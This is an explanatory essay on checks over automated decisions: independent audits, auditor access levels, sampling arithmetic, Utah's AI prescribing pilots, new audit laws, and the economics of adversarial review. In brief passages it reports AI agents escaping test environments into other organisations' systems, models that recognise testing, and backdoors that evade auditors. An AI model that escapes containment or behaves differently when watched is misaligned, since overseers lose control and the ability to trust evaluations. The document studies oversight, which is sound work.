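# Institutional checks on automated decisions: audits, adversarial review and independent sources of information

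## Automated decisions and the limits of their operators' control

An automated decision is a decision about a person or organisation that software makes or largely determines. Governments use such software to select benefit claims for investigation and to sort visa applications. Companies use it to screen job candidates, and since October 2026 one company has used it in Utah to prescribe acne medicine. Some of these systems act alone. In others, an official or a doctor signs the result, but the decision still counts as automated if that person nearly always approves the software's output. The operator is the body that runs the system and is responsible for its decisions, whether or not it built the system. If a welfare agency buys a fraud-detection model from a software firm, the agency is the operator and the firm is the vendor.

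An institutional check is a standing arrangement that lets someone outside the operator's control find out, challenge or stop what a system does. Examples include a court that can quash a decision and an ombudsman with a right to see the files. Three such checks recur in proposals for governing automated decisions. In an independent audit, a party with no stake in the result examines the system against a stated standard. California passed a law on standards for such examiners of AI in 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In adversarial review, parties with opposed aims put evidence and criticism before a judge, as prosecution and defence do in an English or American criminal trial. Plural sources are several channels of information about a system, none of which is controlled by the operator or by another source,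 such as an agency's statistics, an advice charity's case files and a university's survey of claimants.

Defenders of these checks often also argue that the checks make automated decisions legitimate, which can mean two things. Normative legitimacy is the right to decide for others, which only argument can establish. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has that right, which researchers measure with surveys and experiments. Nine in ten claimants could trust an agency that breaks the law governing it, and an agency that follows fair rules exactly could still anger nearly everyone. A survey in which people trust audited systems more than unaudited ones is therefore evidence about perceived legitimacy, but it doesn't show whether the systems deserve that trust.

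### How operators lose control

In older administrative software, programmers wrote the rule. If a claimant's income exceeded a limit, the program refused the claim, and anyone who could read the code could trace the refusal to its cause. A machine-learning model's rule comes from past cases. A training procedure adjusts thousands to billions of numerical settings until the outputs match the recorded outcomes, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. If investigators used to look hardest at claimants in one district, recorded frauds will cluster there, and the model may treat an address in that district as a sign of fraud, although no one at the agency chose this policy or knows it exists.

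Even when a decision rule is simple enough to read, the operator may not be able to inspect it. A vendor may keep its code, training data and test results as trade secrets and sell an agency only a score for each claim. The agency is then responsible for decisions it cannot explain. Vendors also retrain and replace their models, so an earlier evaluation may describe a model no longer in use.

Requiring a human signature does not restore control over an automated decision if the person who signs depends on the system for the facts. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how officials can keep formal sign-off while the practical work of judgement moves to the software that retrieves records, ranks them and drafts the decision. Niu compares this to the imperial Chinese court, where emperors held the right to decide but could not read every report from a large territory. Under the Tang dynasty,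 the eunuchs who carried documents to the throne came to control which reports arrived first, and so which problems the emperor treated as urgent. They did not always need to falsify anything. Caseworkers today are in a similar position. Approving a polished draft takes little effort and rebuilding the underlying record takes a lot, so deferring to the system is a reasonable response to workload and not just a personal failing.

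Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where state capacity and digital administration were greater, after controlling for growth in the AI sector. Niu considers this consistent with well-organised administrations absorbing their failures before outsiders notice. But the same pattern would appear if those administrations failed less often, so Niu's account of how deference arises is the stronger part of the argument.

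An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, may take steps that its operator never asked for. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. Both companies had told the European Commission before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission, which can investigate and fine AI developers under the European Union's AI Act, asked both companies for more information in October.

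In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent questions and is assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research. *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reports a Commission official's answer that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. So far the Commission has relied heavily on what the two operators tell it.

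### A fraud model and 100,000 claims

Most losses of control are less dramatic than an agent in someone else's network, and even people who handle the cases every day may not notice them. For example, an agency might have 100,000 benefit claims, 1% of them fraudulent. Its model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, and the agency sends each flagged claimant a letter suspending payment.

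| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 people who get the letter, 4,950 are honest, or 85%. The chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 0.15. Yet the model does reasonably well by the usual measures. It classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly, so its vendor could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. Most letters go to honest people because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces more flags than a 90% detection rate among the frauds. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same model would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 4,500 honest ones, and only a third of the letters would go to honest people. An agency can therefore learn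 little from a test on another agency's caseload about how many innocent people it will accuse.

A claimant who receives a letter may know that she is honest, but she cannot know that 4,949 other honest people got the same letter. If she appeals and wins, the tribunal corrects only her case. A caseworker with fifty flagged files would have about forty-two from honest claimants, and might notice this if she investigated each file without treating the flag as evidence. She would still not see the cases of the 100 fraudulent claimants that the model missed.

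The agency holds all 100,000 records, but those records alone don't give it the table above, which depends on knowing who is honest. If the agency counts every flag as a fraud caught, it will report 5,850 frauds. Someone with access to the whole caseload and the authority to reinvestigate could draw 200 flagged claims at random, find that about 169 were honest, and so establish beyond reasonable doubt that most flagged claims are honest. The agency could do this itself, but it has less reason than an outsider to want the answer, particularly if it has already announced the savings.

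An update to the model can make matters worse without anyone intending it. If the new version flags 6% of honest claims instead of 5%, another 990 honest people get letters. The agency sees its flags rise from 5,850 to 6,840, but an increase in fraud could cause the same rise.

### Review from inside and from outside

Operators often answer such worries by pointing to the people who check the system's work. Utah's prescribing pilots show what that kind of review covers and what outsiders add to it. In October 2026 the state let Nolla Health begin using AI to issue first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A patient scans her face with an app and fills in her medical history. The software then scores the acne, picks a treatment from eight creams and other topical medicines,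 and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirement of a licensed prescriber for the pilot.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of physician review for Nolla's prescribing app. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. For patients 101 to 500, the app issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a human. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

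Loosening review as evidence comes in is sensible for low-risk drugs, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it also means that reviewers catch fewer errors. Suppose that the app issues 300 prescriptions in a month and three of them are wrong. In the second stage, a physician reviews all three. In the third, a random sample of 30 has about a 27% chance of including at least one. Reports of side effects will reveal some of the others, but a patient whose cream doesn't work may never report it. If the reviewing physicians see only the photographs and answers that the app collected, then like Niu's emperor, they have the right to overrule decisions but little independent means of knowing when they should.

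According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office has a statutory duty to audit companies in its programme and can end an agreement at any time. Independent technical firms and academic health organisations examine decision logs, with patients' identities removed, and stress-test the safety rules. A serious adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and all prescriptions then go back to full physician review. Nolla does not control the office, so the office's oversight is an institutional check. It is less clearly an independent audit, because the office co-signs the agreements and has fostering innovation as one of its three objectives, which gives it some stake in the pilots' success.

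Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, is an early example of what outsiders can contribute. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and its clinicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system, a practice known as red teaming, found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The red team's findings are compatible with the lack of reported incidents because the monthly figures describe ordinary use, while a red team looks for what a hostile user could do.

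In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) protested that the state had gone ahead with the pilot without consulting it, and argued that every refill requires clinical reassessment. Eleven of its fourteen members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list. The agreement now also requires 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move to lighter review, instead of 250 in total. Nolla then became the first company to meet the board before approval. As a result, HealthDay reported, a physician chosen by the board oversees the review of Nolla's prescriptions. Pilots don't need the board's approval, but its objection still changed who oversees the reviewers, which agreement between Nolla's software and its physicians would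 not have done.

### Five views of outside checks

Advocates of independent audits hold that a qualified examiner with real access and no stake in the result can establish what a system does and report what its operator would rather leave out. Supporters of adversarial review argue that opponents who gain from exposing each other's errors will bring a judge evidence that no neutral examiner would have looked for. Those who favour plural sources think any single examiner is too easy to mislead or capture, so they want several sources that are unlikely to fail at the same time. Deliberative democrats hold that binding decisions are legitimate when they can be justified through public reasoning among free and equal people. They therefore think accuracy is not enough, and that the people a system affects must be able to demand reasons and contest the policy itself. Sceptics reply that operators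 can deprive these checks of resources, stage them or pay for favourable results, and that a check that finds no problems may make a harmful system seem more trustworthy than it is.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Auditors commonly need the operator's permission and money, and people disagree about whether they can find and publish the truth under those conditions. Argument between opponents might guide a judge who knows less than either of them, or it might favor the better advocate. Several sources add little if they all draw on the same data and err on the same cases. The Dutch and Australian benefit scandals provide some evidence, because someone eventually exposed the automated systems behind them, and it matters who did so and how late. The remaining dispute, which is partly one of principle, is whether checks make people more willing to accept automated decisions and whether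 people would be right to accept them for that reason.

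## The case for independent audits

A company's or agency's claim that its software is safe or fair usually depends on facts outsiders cannot see, such as training data, internal test results and records of past failures. Publishing all of them would let fraudsters study the scoring rules of a benefit model and let criminals look for gaps in the safeguards of a powerful AI system. Even harmless documents mean little to readers without the training to interpret them. Advocates of independent audits conclude that the public needs a trusted examiner who sees the confidential facts and reports a conclusion others can rely on. Investors, for example, never see a company's invoices but rely on an accounting firm that has checked a sample of them and signed an opinion on the accounts.

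*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument at length to the developers of the most capable AI models. It also argues that audits help careful developers compete. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one without spending the money, and can undercut it if buyers cannot tell the two apart. A credible audit lets buyers and insurers identify the careful developer and reward it. Brundage and colleagues also expect developers to fix problems earlier when they know that an outsider will look, and auditors who work with several companies to spread good methods among them.

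Outside examiners find problems. Brundage and colleagues cite two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then fixed. But the developers had agreed to those tests, so the example is weaker evidence of what audits would achieve at unwilling companies.

### The steps of an audit

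Suppose a legislature orders an audit of the fraud model described earlier, which flags 5,850 of an agency's 100,000 benefit claims, including 4,950 honest ones. The auditor first decides whether to examine the model alone or the whole process by which a flag leads to a letter suspending someone's payments. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a part as if it were the whole, which they call an abstraction error. Much of the harm here comes from the agency suspending payments before anyone investigates, and an auditor who tested only the model would miss that.

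The auditor also needs a standard. The model easily passes if it must classify at least 90% of claims correctly, but it fails badly if most people who lose their payments must have committed fraud, because 85% of them are honest. Whoever writes the standard therefore determines much of the result before the audit begins. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures where necessary instead of confirming the ones the company prefers.

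The auditor would want the full list of claims, each version of the model, the caseworkers' instructions and permission to interview staff in private. She might rerun the model on old claims, reinvestigate a random sample of the flagged ones and time how long caseworkers spend on each file.

Then she writes a report setting out what she examined, what she could not examine, what she found and how sure she is. The agency sees a draft and can correct factual errors, but it has no say over the conclusions. If some details would help fraudsters, the public gets a redacted version and the legislature gets the full one.

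The auditor may recommend that the agency investigate before it suspends payments, but she cannot make it do so. Someone with power over the agency, such as a minister, a regulator or a court, has to require the correction. Follow-up matters as much, because her report describes the system on the day she tested it, and the vendor's next update could make her findings out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that every conclusion state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. Auditors would repeat the deep examination from time to time, return after a major change or serious incident, and run automatic checks in between.

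Many audits fall short. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and colleagues identified five general limits of algorithmic audits: scope, independence, level of access, the professionalism of auditors, and disclosure of methods and results. The level of access determines which tests an auditor can run.

### What auditors can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) examines how an auditor's access to a system limits what they can conclude. It borrows the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box".

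| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and read the outputs | Run test sets, and search by hand or by trial and error for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Use that information to guide the search |
| White-box | The model's numerical settings, its intermediate calculations and the ability to train it further | Compute which inputs will cause failures, study how the model reaches its outputs, and look for hidden abilities |
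| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal test results and details of how people use the system | Trace problems to the data or the developer's choices, and design better tests |

With black-box access to a hiring model, an auditor can submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Different scores are enough to prove a fault without further access, but matching scores show only how the model treats the applications she tested, out of a practically unlimited number. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the fault.

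White-box access makes the search for failures far more efficient. The auditor can calculate which small changes to an application would move its score the most, and use them to find a failure. This matters for faults that almost never appear by chance, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden response that only a particular input triggers. The auditor can also briefly train the model on a task that it refuses or fails to perform. If the model can then do the task, it probably already had the ability.

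Auditors learn more from finding a dangerous ability than from failing to find one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as lower bounds, since a model can do at least what it did in the test and perhaps much more when users try things the testers did not. Some models now also recognise when they are being tested. A researcher named Chan told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that evaluators have to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave in real use.

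Some faults lie outside the model. The fraud model's numerical settings, for example, don't record the frauds that investigators missed in districts where they seldom looked. An auditor would find this problem by asking how the agency collected its cases. An auditor with white-box access therefore still needs the documents and data, and may well learn more about a benefits system from them than from the model.

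Developers object that deep access exposes their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run any analysis they like on a model that stays on the developer's computers, without being able to copy it. Secure rooms and confidentiality agreements, which other industries already use in audits, give further protection. Developers have also argued that direct access is unnecessary. When the EU was drafting its AI law in 2021, Google told legislators that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output audits. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

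In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading AI models worked with black-box access and a few summary documents. Some now see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company, which makes the Claude models, had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's stated reason is that some of the information behind its safety decisions would help malicious users or has commercial value, so evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions.

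Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Other evaluators have more restrictive terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

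METR's access goes well beyond black-box testing but falls short of full white-box access. The ban on customer data also seems to prevent METR from drawing a random sample of what the system did in ordinary use, which is one of the most useful things an auditor can do.

### How many cases an auditor needs

An auditor can detect errors with a small random sample. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong and the auditor draws *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 1% of decisions are wrong, she needs 299 cases to bring that chance to 95%. For other low error rates, the number of cases needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the error rate. This number is almost the same whether the agency made 100,000 decisions or ten million.

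Errors that fall on a small group are much harder to find this way. If a group makes up 2% of the caseload and 1% of the decisions about its members are wrong, only one decision in 5,000 is an error affecting that group. The auditor then needs about 15,000 random cases for the same 95% chance of finding one. If each reinvestigation takes half a day, that is 7,500 working days. Only about 300 of those cases would come from the group, and only those can reveal the errors she is looking for. She could draw 300 cases directly from the group and finish in 150 days, but she would need records showing who belongs to it. An agency that does not record ethnicity or disability may be unable to supply them.

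Finding one error shows that errors happen, but reveals little about how often. If an auditor finds three errors in 300 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of a percentage point takes about 6,000 cases. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% in one group and 1% in another, the auditor needs roughly 2,300 cases from each. A group that makes up 2% of 100,000 claimants has only 2,000 members, so she might as well examine them all.

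All these figures assume that the auditor draws a random sample of real cases herself and can find out the right answer in each. If the agency picks the cases, 300 files without errors don't show how common errors are in the rest. Black-box access doesn't meet the first condition, because inputs that an auditor invents are not a random sample of real claims. Random sampling is also a poor way to look for rare disasters, since she would need about three million cases to detect a failure that occurs once in a million uses. This is one reason why auditors of powerful AI models want to search inside the model instead.

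### How much confidence a report deserves

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work, and few readers will study the methods. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose grading audits on a scale of four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, given what the auditor could see. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to accept from the company without verification.

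At AAL-1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. A reader has to assume that the company supplied the right model and did not hide unfavourable results. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at this level and recommend it as the baseline for all developers near the frontier. At AAL-2, which they set as a near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential material, checks more of the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company, including in its information security and in the models it uses only internally. She depends less on the company's honesty, but a company determined to deceive her could still succeed.

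AAL-3 extends the direct checks and relies on fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, verification is continuous, and the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is feasible yet, technically or organisationally, and they call for research and trial audits to change that. Ruling out deception is much harder than finding mistakes that a careless company has left in its files. A dishonest company could submit a safer model than the one it sells, or omit a training run from its records. To rule this out without relying on the company's staff, an auditor would have to confirm, for example, that the model she tested is the one customers use, and account for the company's use of computing power.

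The feasible audits are therefore weakest against the companies that most need auditing. Advocates can reply that lying to an auditor takes effort, involves more people and leaves evidence for a later investigation or a whistleblower. Publishing the grade would at least let readers know that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest level, does not rule out lying, but only if they understand the grades and companies don't advertise AAL-1 as a seal of approval.

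### In-house, public and private auditors

A company's own staff have the best access to the system and know it well, but they are under pressure to approve products on time, and members of a close-knit team can talk each other out of their doubts. Brundage and colleagues accept that internal testing is necessary but think it can't give outsiders much reason for confidence.

Government auditors have no product to sell, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists or keep up with AI development. They favour private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, with governments setting minimum requirements, accrediting the auditors and punishing negligent ones. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and stand to gain from such a market. The paper's case against public auditors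 is also weaker outside frontier AI. A government needs competent investigators and a random sample to establish that most people who got a suspension letter were honest, and many national audit offices already have legal access to agencies' files.

Audits of AI developers cannot replace audits of the agencies and companies that use their models, because a sound model can still do harm in a badly designed benefits process. Brundage and colleagues cover only the developers and leave assessment of particular uses to other bodies. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other businesses that did not build it.

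*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that judges defer to agencies that have undergone audits. Judges are poorly placed to inspect a model, and the promise of deference would give agencies a reason to let auditors in. Deference makes most sense when someone challenges a system as a whole. An auditor who finds that 99% of decisions are correct has not examined the case of a claimant who says hers is among the other 1%. If the court deferred to the agency on her claim, the audit would leave her worse off.

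### Audit laws and proposals in 2026

In July 2026, Axios reported that safety testing still depended on companies voluntarily cooperating with outside evaluators. New York City already required bias audits of hiring software, but no American state required an outside audit of the largest AI developers.

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' briefings, the Act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor, who must have technical expertise in the safety of such models, reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days the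 company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The auditor's checks cover the developer's own plan for managing catastrophic risks, so a company that writes an undemanding plan may find it easier to comply. The penalties for skipping the audit are also small: a fine of up to $1 million the first time, which is at most 0.2% of the company's revenue, and up to $3 million after that. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Act does not cover wrongful benefit suspensions, however many there are.

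California has started by regulating auditors, through two laws described by Mondaq that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9. Neither law requires anyone to have an audit. From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to audit compliance with the state's AI laws. They may not review their own earlier work, have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who held material responsibility for the same matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit as well as its results. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of government-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations. It also gives developers an incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the developer's audit under SB 813 "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

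Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to move faster. They must publish the criteria for the higher tier by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the auditor registry by December 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also convened a group of experts, whose advice Newsom released on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the group wants the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The group would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

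According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the group recommends that auditors hold licences the state can revoke, and asks the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. Assigning them would remove a source of conflicts of interest, because companies would no longer choose their own auditors. Starting December 7, legislators can introduce bills to enact these recommendations.

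Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on July 23. It would create a national system of audits for the largest developers. The government would license competing private verifiers and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a verifier would have to judge whether a company's safety measures are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. That is harder to judge than whether the company followed its own plan. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

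The original bill would have barred states from adding their own audit requirements. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Trahan published an outline on November 19 that would let stricter state laws stand, though she has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) adds that the new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. The present Congress ends in early January, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

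Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes a law with five elements, including testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, government agencies or authorised third parties would run the tests and could block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Auditors, or the officials behind them, would then have a power that the Illinois law does not give them. In a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also argues that complying with AI law should not protect a company from liability for harm. thezvi agrees about liability but doubts that the tests and audits would have any real force.

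The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the company does not choose its examiner. For software that screens job applicants, assesses benefit claims or helps decide visa applications, Article 43 of the AI Act generally lets developers certify their own compliance without an outside auditor.

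## The case for adversarial review

An auditor with no stake in the result has no reason to hide a fault, but she has little reason to spend another week looking for one, since her fee is usually the same whether or not she finds it. Supporters of adversarial review think this lack of motive is a bigger problem than bias. A claimant who has lost her income will go through three years of bank statements to show that an overpayment never happened. She also knows things about her case that no auditor would think to ask about. Her bias is obvious, so a judge can allow for it, and her opponent will point out whatever she exaggerates or leaves out.

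The alternative to an adversarial procedure is an inquisitorial one, in which the judge or a neutral investigator gathers the evidence. In France, for example, an investigating judge prepares the most serious criminal cases and must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. Economists have studied when opposing parties would give a judge better information than a neutral investigator would.

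### Why advocates search harder

The best-known economic argument for hiring two biased people instead of one neutral one is in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999). Tirole had already set out a simple version in *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993). Suppose a legislature must decide whether to extend the fraud model to other benefits, scrap it or leave it as it is. There may be evidence for extending it, such as frauds that caseworkers would have missed, and evidence for scrapping it, such as honest people whose payments it stopped. If only one kind turns up, the legislature acts on it. If both or neither turn up, it changes nothing.

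The legislature would find it hard to pay for evidence by the piece, because nobody can describe good evidence in a contract before finding it. Tirole therefore assumes that pay depends on the decision, as a lawyer's fee may depend on whether the client wins. Suppose each search costs the investigator £100 of effort and succeeds 60% of the time, and she gets a bonus if the policy changes in either direction. If she searches on one side only, she has a 60% chance of the bonus. Searching on both sides lowers that chance to 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, because the policy changes only when exactly one search succeeds. No bonus is large enough to make her search on both sides, since she would do twice the work for a smaller chance of getting it.

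If each search succeeds with probability *x* and the bonus is *b*, the second search changes her expected bonus by *x*(1 − 2*x*)*b*. This is never positive when *x* is one half or more. When evidence is harder to find, a large enough bonus will get her to do the second search, but it is expensive. At *x* = 0.2 the bonus has to be about £833, and the legislature pays £267 on average for £200 of effort.

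The legislature can solve the problem by using two advocates. It promises one a bonus if it extends the model and the other a bonus if it scraps the model. An advocate who searches has a 60% chance of finding evidence. If both search, each wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about £417 therefore just covers her £100 of effort on average, and an advocate who doesn't search gets nothing. Both sides search, and the legislature pays £200 on average.

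Evidence often arrives gradually, and an advocate may give up once her opponent finds some, because the best she can then hope for is no change. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) showed that having the advocates search in turn can cost less. If the first finds evidence, the decision-maker pays the second for preserving the status quo. Many hearings follow a similar order, with the agency stating its grounds before the claimant answers, although this takes longer than having both sides prepare at once.

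The argument is weaker where someone can pay for evidence directly. In Tirole's model, a single investigator paid for each piece of evidence would search on both sides. Auditors may also lose work if they become known for missing faults. But Kim (2014) extended the theory to contracts that depend on the information provided and still found partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

Advocates also hide evidence that hurts their side. The advocate for extending the fraud model might discover how many honest people it accuses and keep quiet. If her opponent doesn't discover this too, the legislature will leave a harmful model in place. Tirole points out that a single investigator faces a similar temptation. If she finds evidence on both sides, she can hide one piece so that the policy changes and she gets her bonus.

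### What silence tells a judge

A party gains less by concealing evidence if the judge draws conclusions from its silence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared a judge who hears two interested parties with one who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as the parties. Hearing the parties was strictly better because the judge could assign the burden of proof, which determines who loses if neither party proves anything.

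Suppose that half of all contested decisions are wrong. The operator keeps the records, so it can prove its case in 90% of the decisions that are right. The claimant can prove theirs in only 30% of the decisions that are wrong.

| | Decision is right | Decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A party proves it | 45% of cases | 15% of cases |
| Both are silent | 5% of cases | 35% of cases |

Both parties are silent in 40% of cases, and in those cases the decision is wrong with probability 0.35 / 0.40, or 0.875. The judge should therefore rule against the operator whenever neither party proves anything. She then errs only when the decision was right and the operator couldn't show it, which is 5% of all cases. A neutral investigator who learns the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two parties' chances, has to guess in the other 40% and is wrong half the time, so she errs in 20% of all cases.

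The judge does better because an operator with good records can usually prove that it was right, so its failure to do so is evidence that it was wrong. The investigator learns nothing from an unsuccessful search, because in the example she is as likely to fail when the decision is right as when it is wrong. If each party could prove its case 60% of the time, the judge would learn nothing from silence either, and she too would err in 20% of cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Shin (1996) described the advantage as one of increasing returns, in which each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last.

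A neutral investigator could sometimes reason the same way. If she had the operator's records, and her searches also found supporting evidence for 90% of right decisions and 30% of wrong ones, she could count finding nothing as evidence against the operator. The example therefore supports placing the burden of proof on the right party at least as strongly as it supports having opponents.

Adversarial review is worse than a neutral investigation when the burden of proof is on the wrong side. If the judge presumes that the operator is right, she errs whenever the decision is wrong and the claimant can't prove it, which is 35% of cases. English courts long presumed that computers were working properly, which helped the Post Office convict branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software.

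Suppose the same chances of proof apply to the fraud model, and all 5,850 people who received a letter contest it. If the tribunal presumes that the agency is right, 3,465 of the 4,950 honest claimants lose. If the agency has to prove its case, every honest claimant wins, but so do 90 of the 900 fraudulent ones. If both kinds of error count equally, the agency should bear the burden of proof unless fewer than one in eight contested decisions are wrong.

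These results assume that parties can hide evidence but can't forge it. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) models parties who can also inflate their evidence, at a cost that rises with the size of the distortion. A judge who understands their incentives can correct for the exaggeration and work out the truth, but the parties waste money on it. If they spend a lot on exaggeration and testimony is otherwise cheap, it is better for the judge to decide how much testimony to hear than to let the parties decide, partly because each party exaggerates less when both must testify. The model leaves out the mistakes a judge would also make if they didn't know how much to discount the evidence.

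Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither adversarial nor inquisitorial procedure is always better. In their model of adversarial procedure, each party produces evidence and shows the judge its most favourable piece, so the judge's estimate depends on the two extremes. In the inquisitorial procedure, an investigator uses the average of a sample. The investigator is neutral but knows less than the parties. How reliable the extremes are depends on the kind of evidence. They can be very informative when the possible results have sharp limits, but one freak result can ruin an estimate based on them.

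Automated decisions often fit Shin's assumptions well, because the operator holds the logs and the claimant may have almost no evidence. In those cases, there is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on the operator, provided that the operator can't alter the logs without leaving traces.

### Rights to contest a decision

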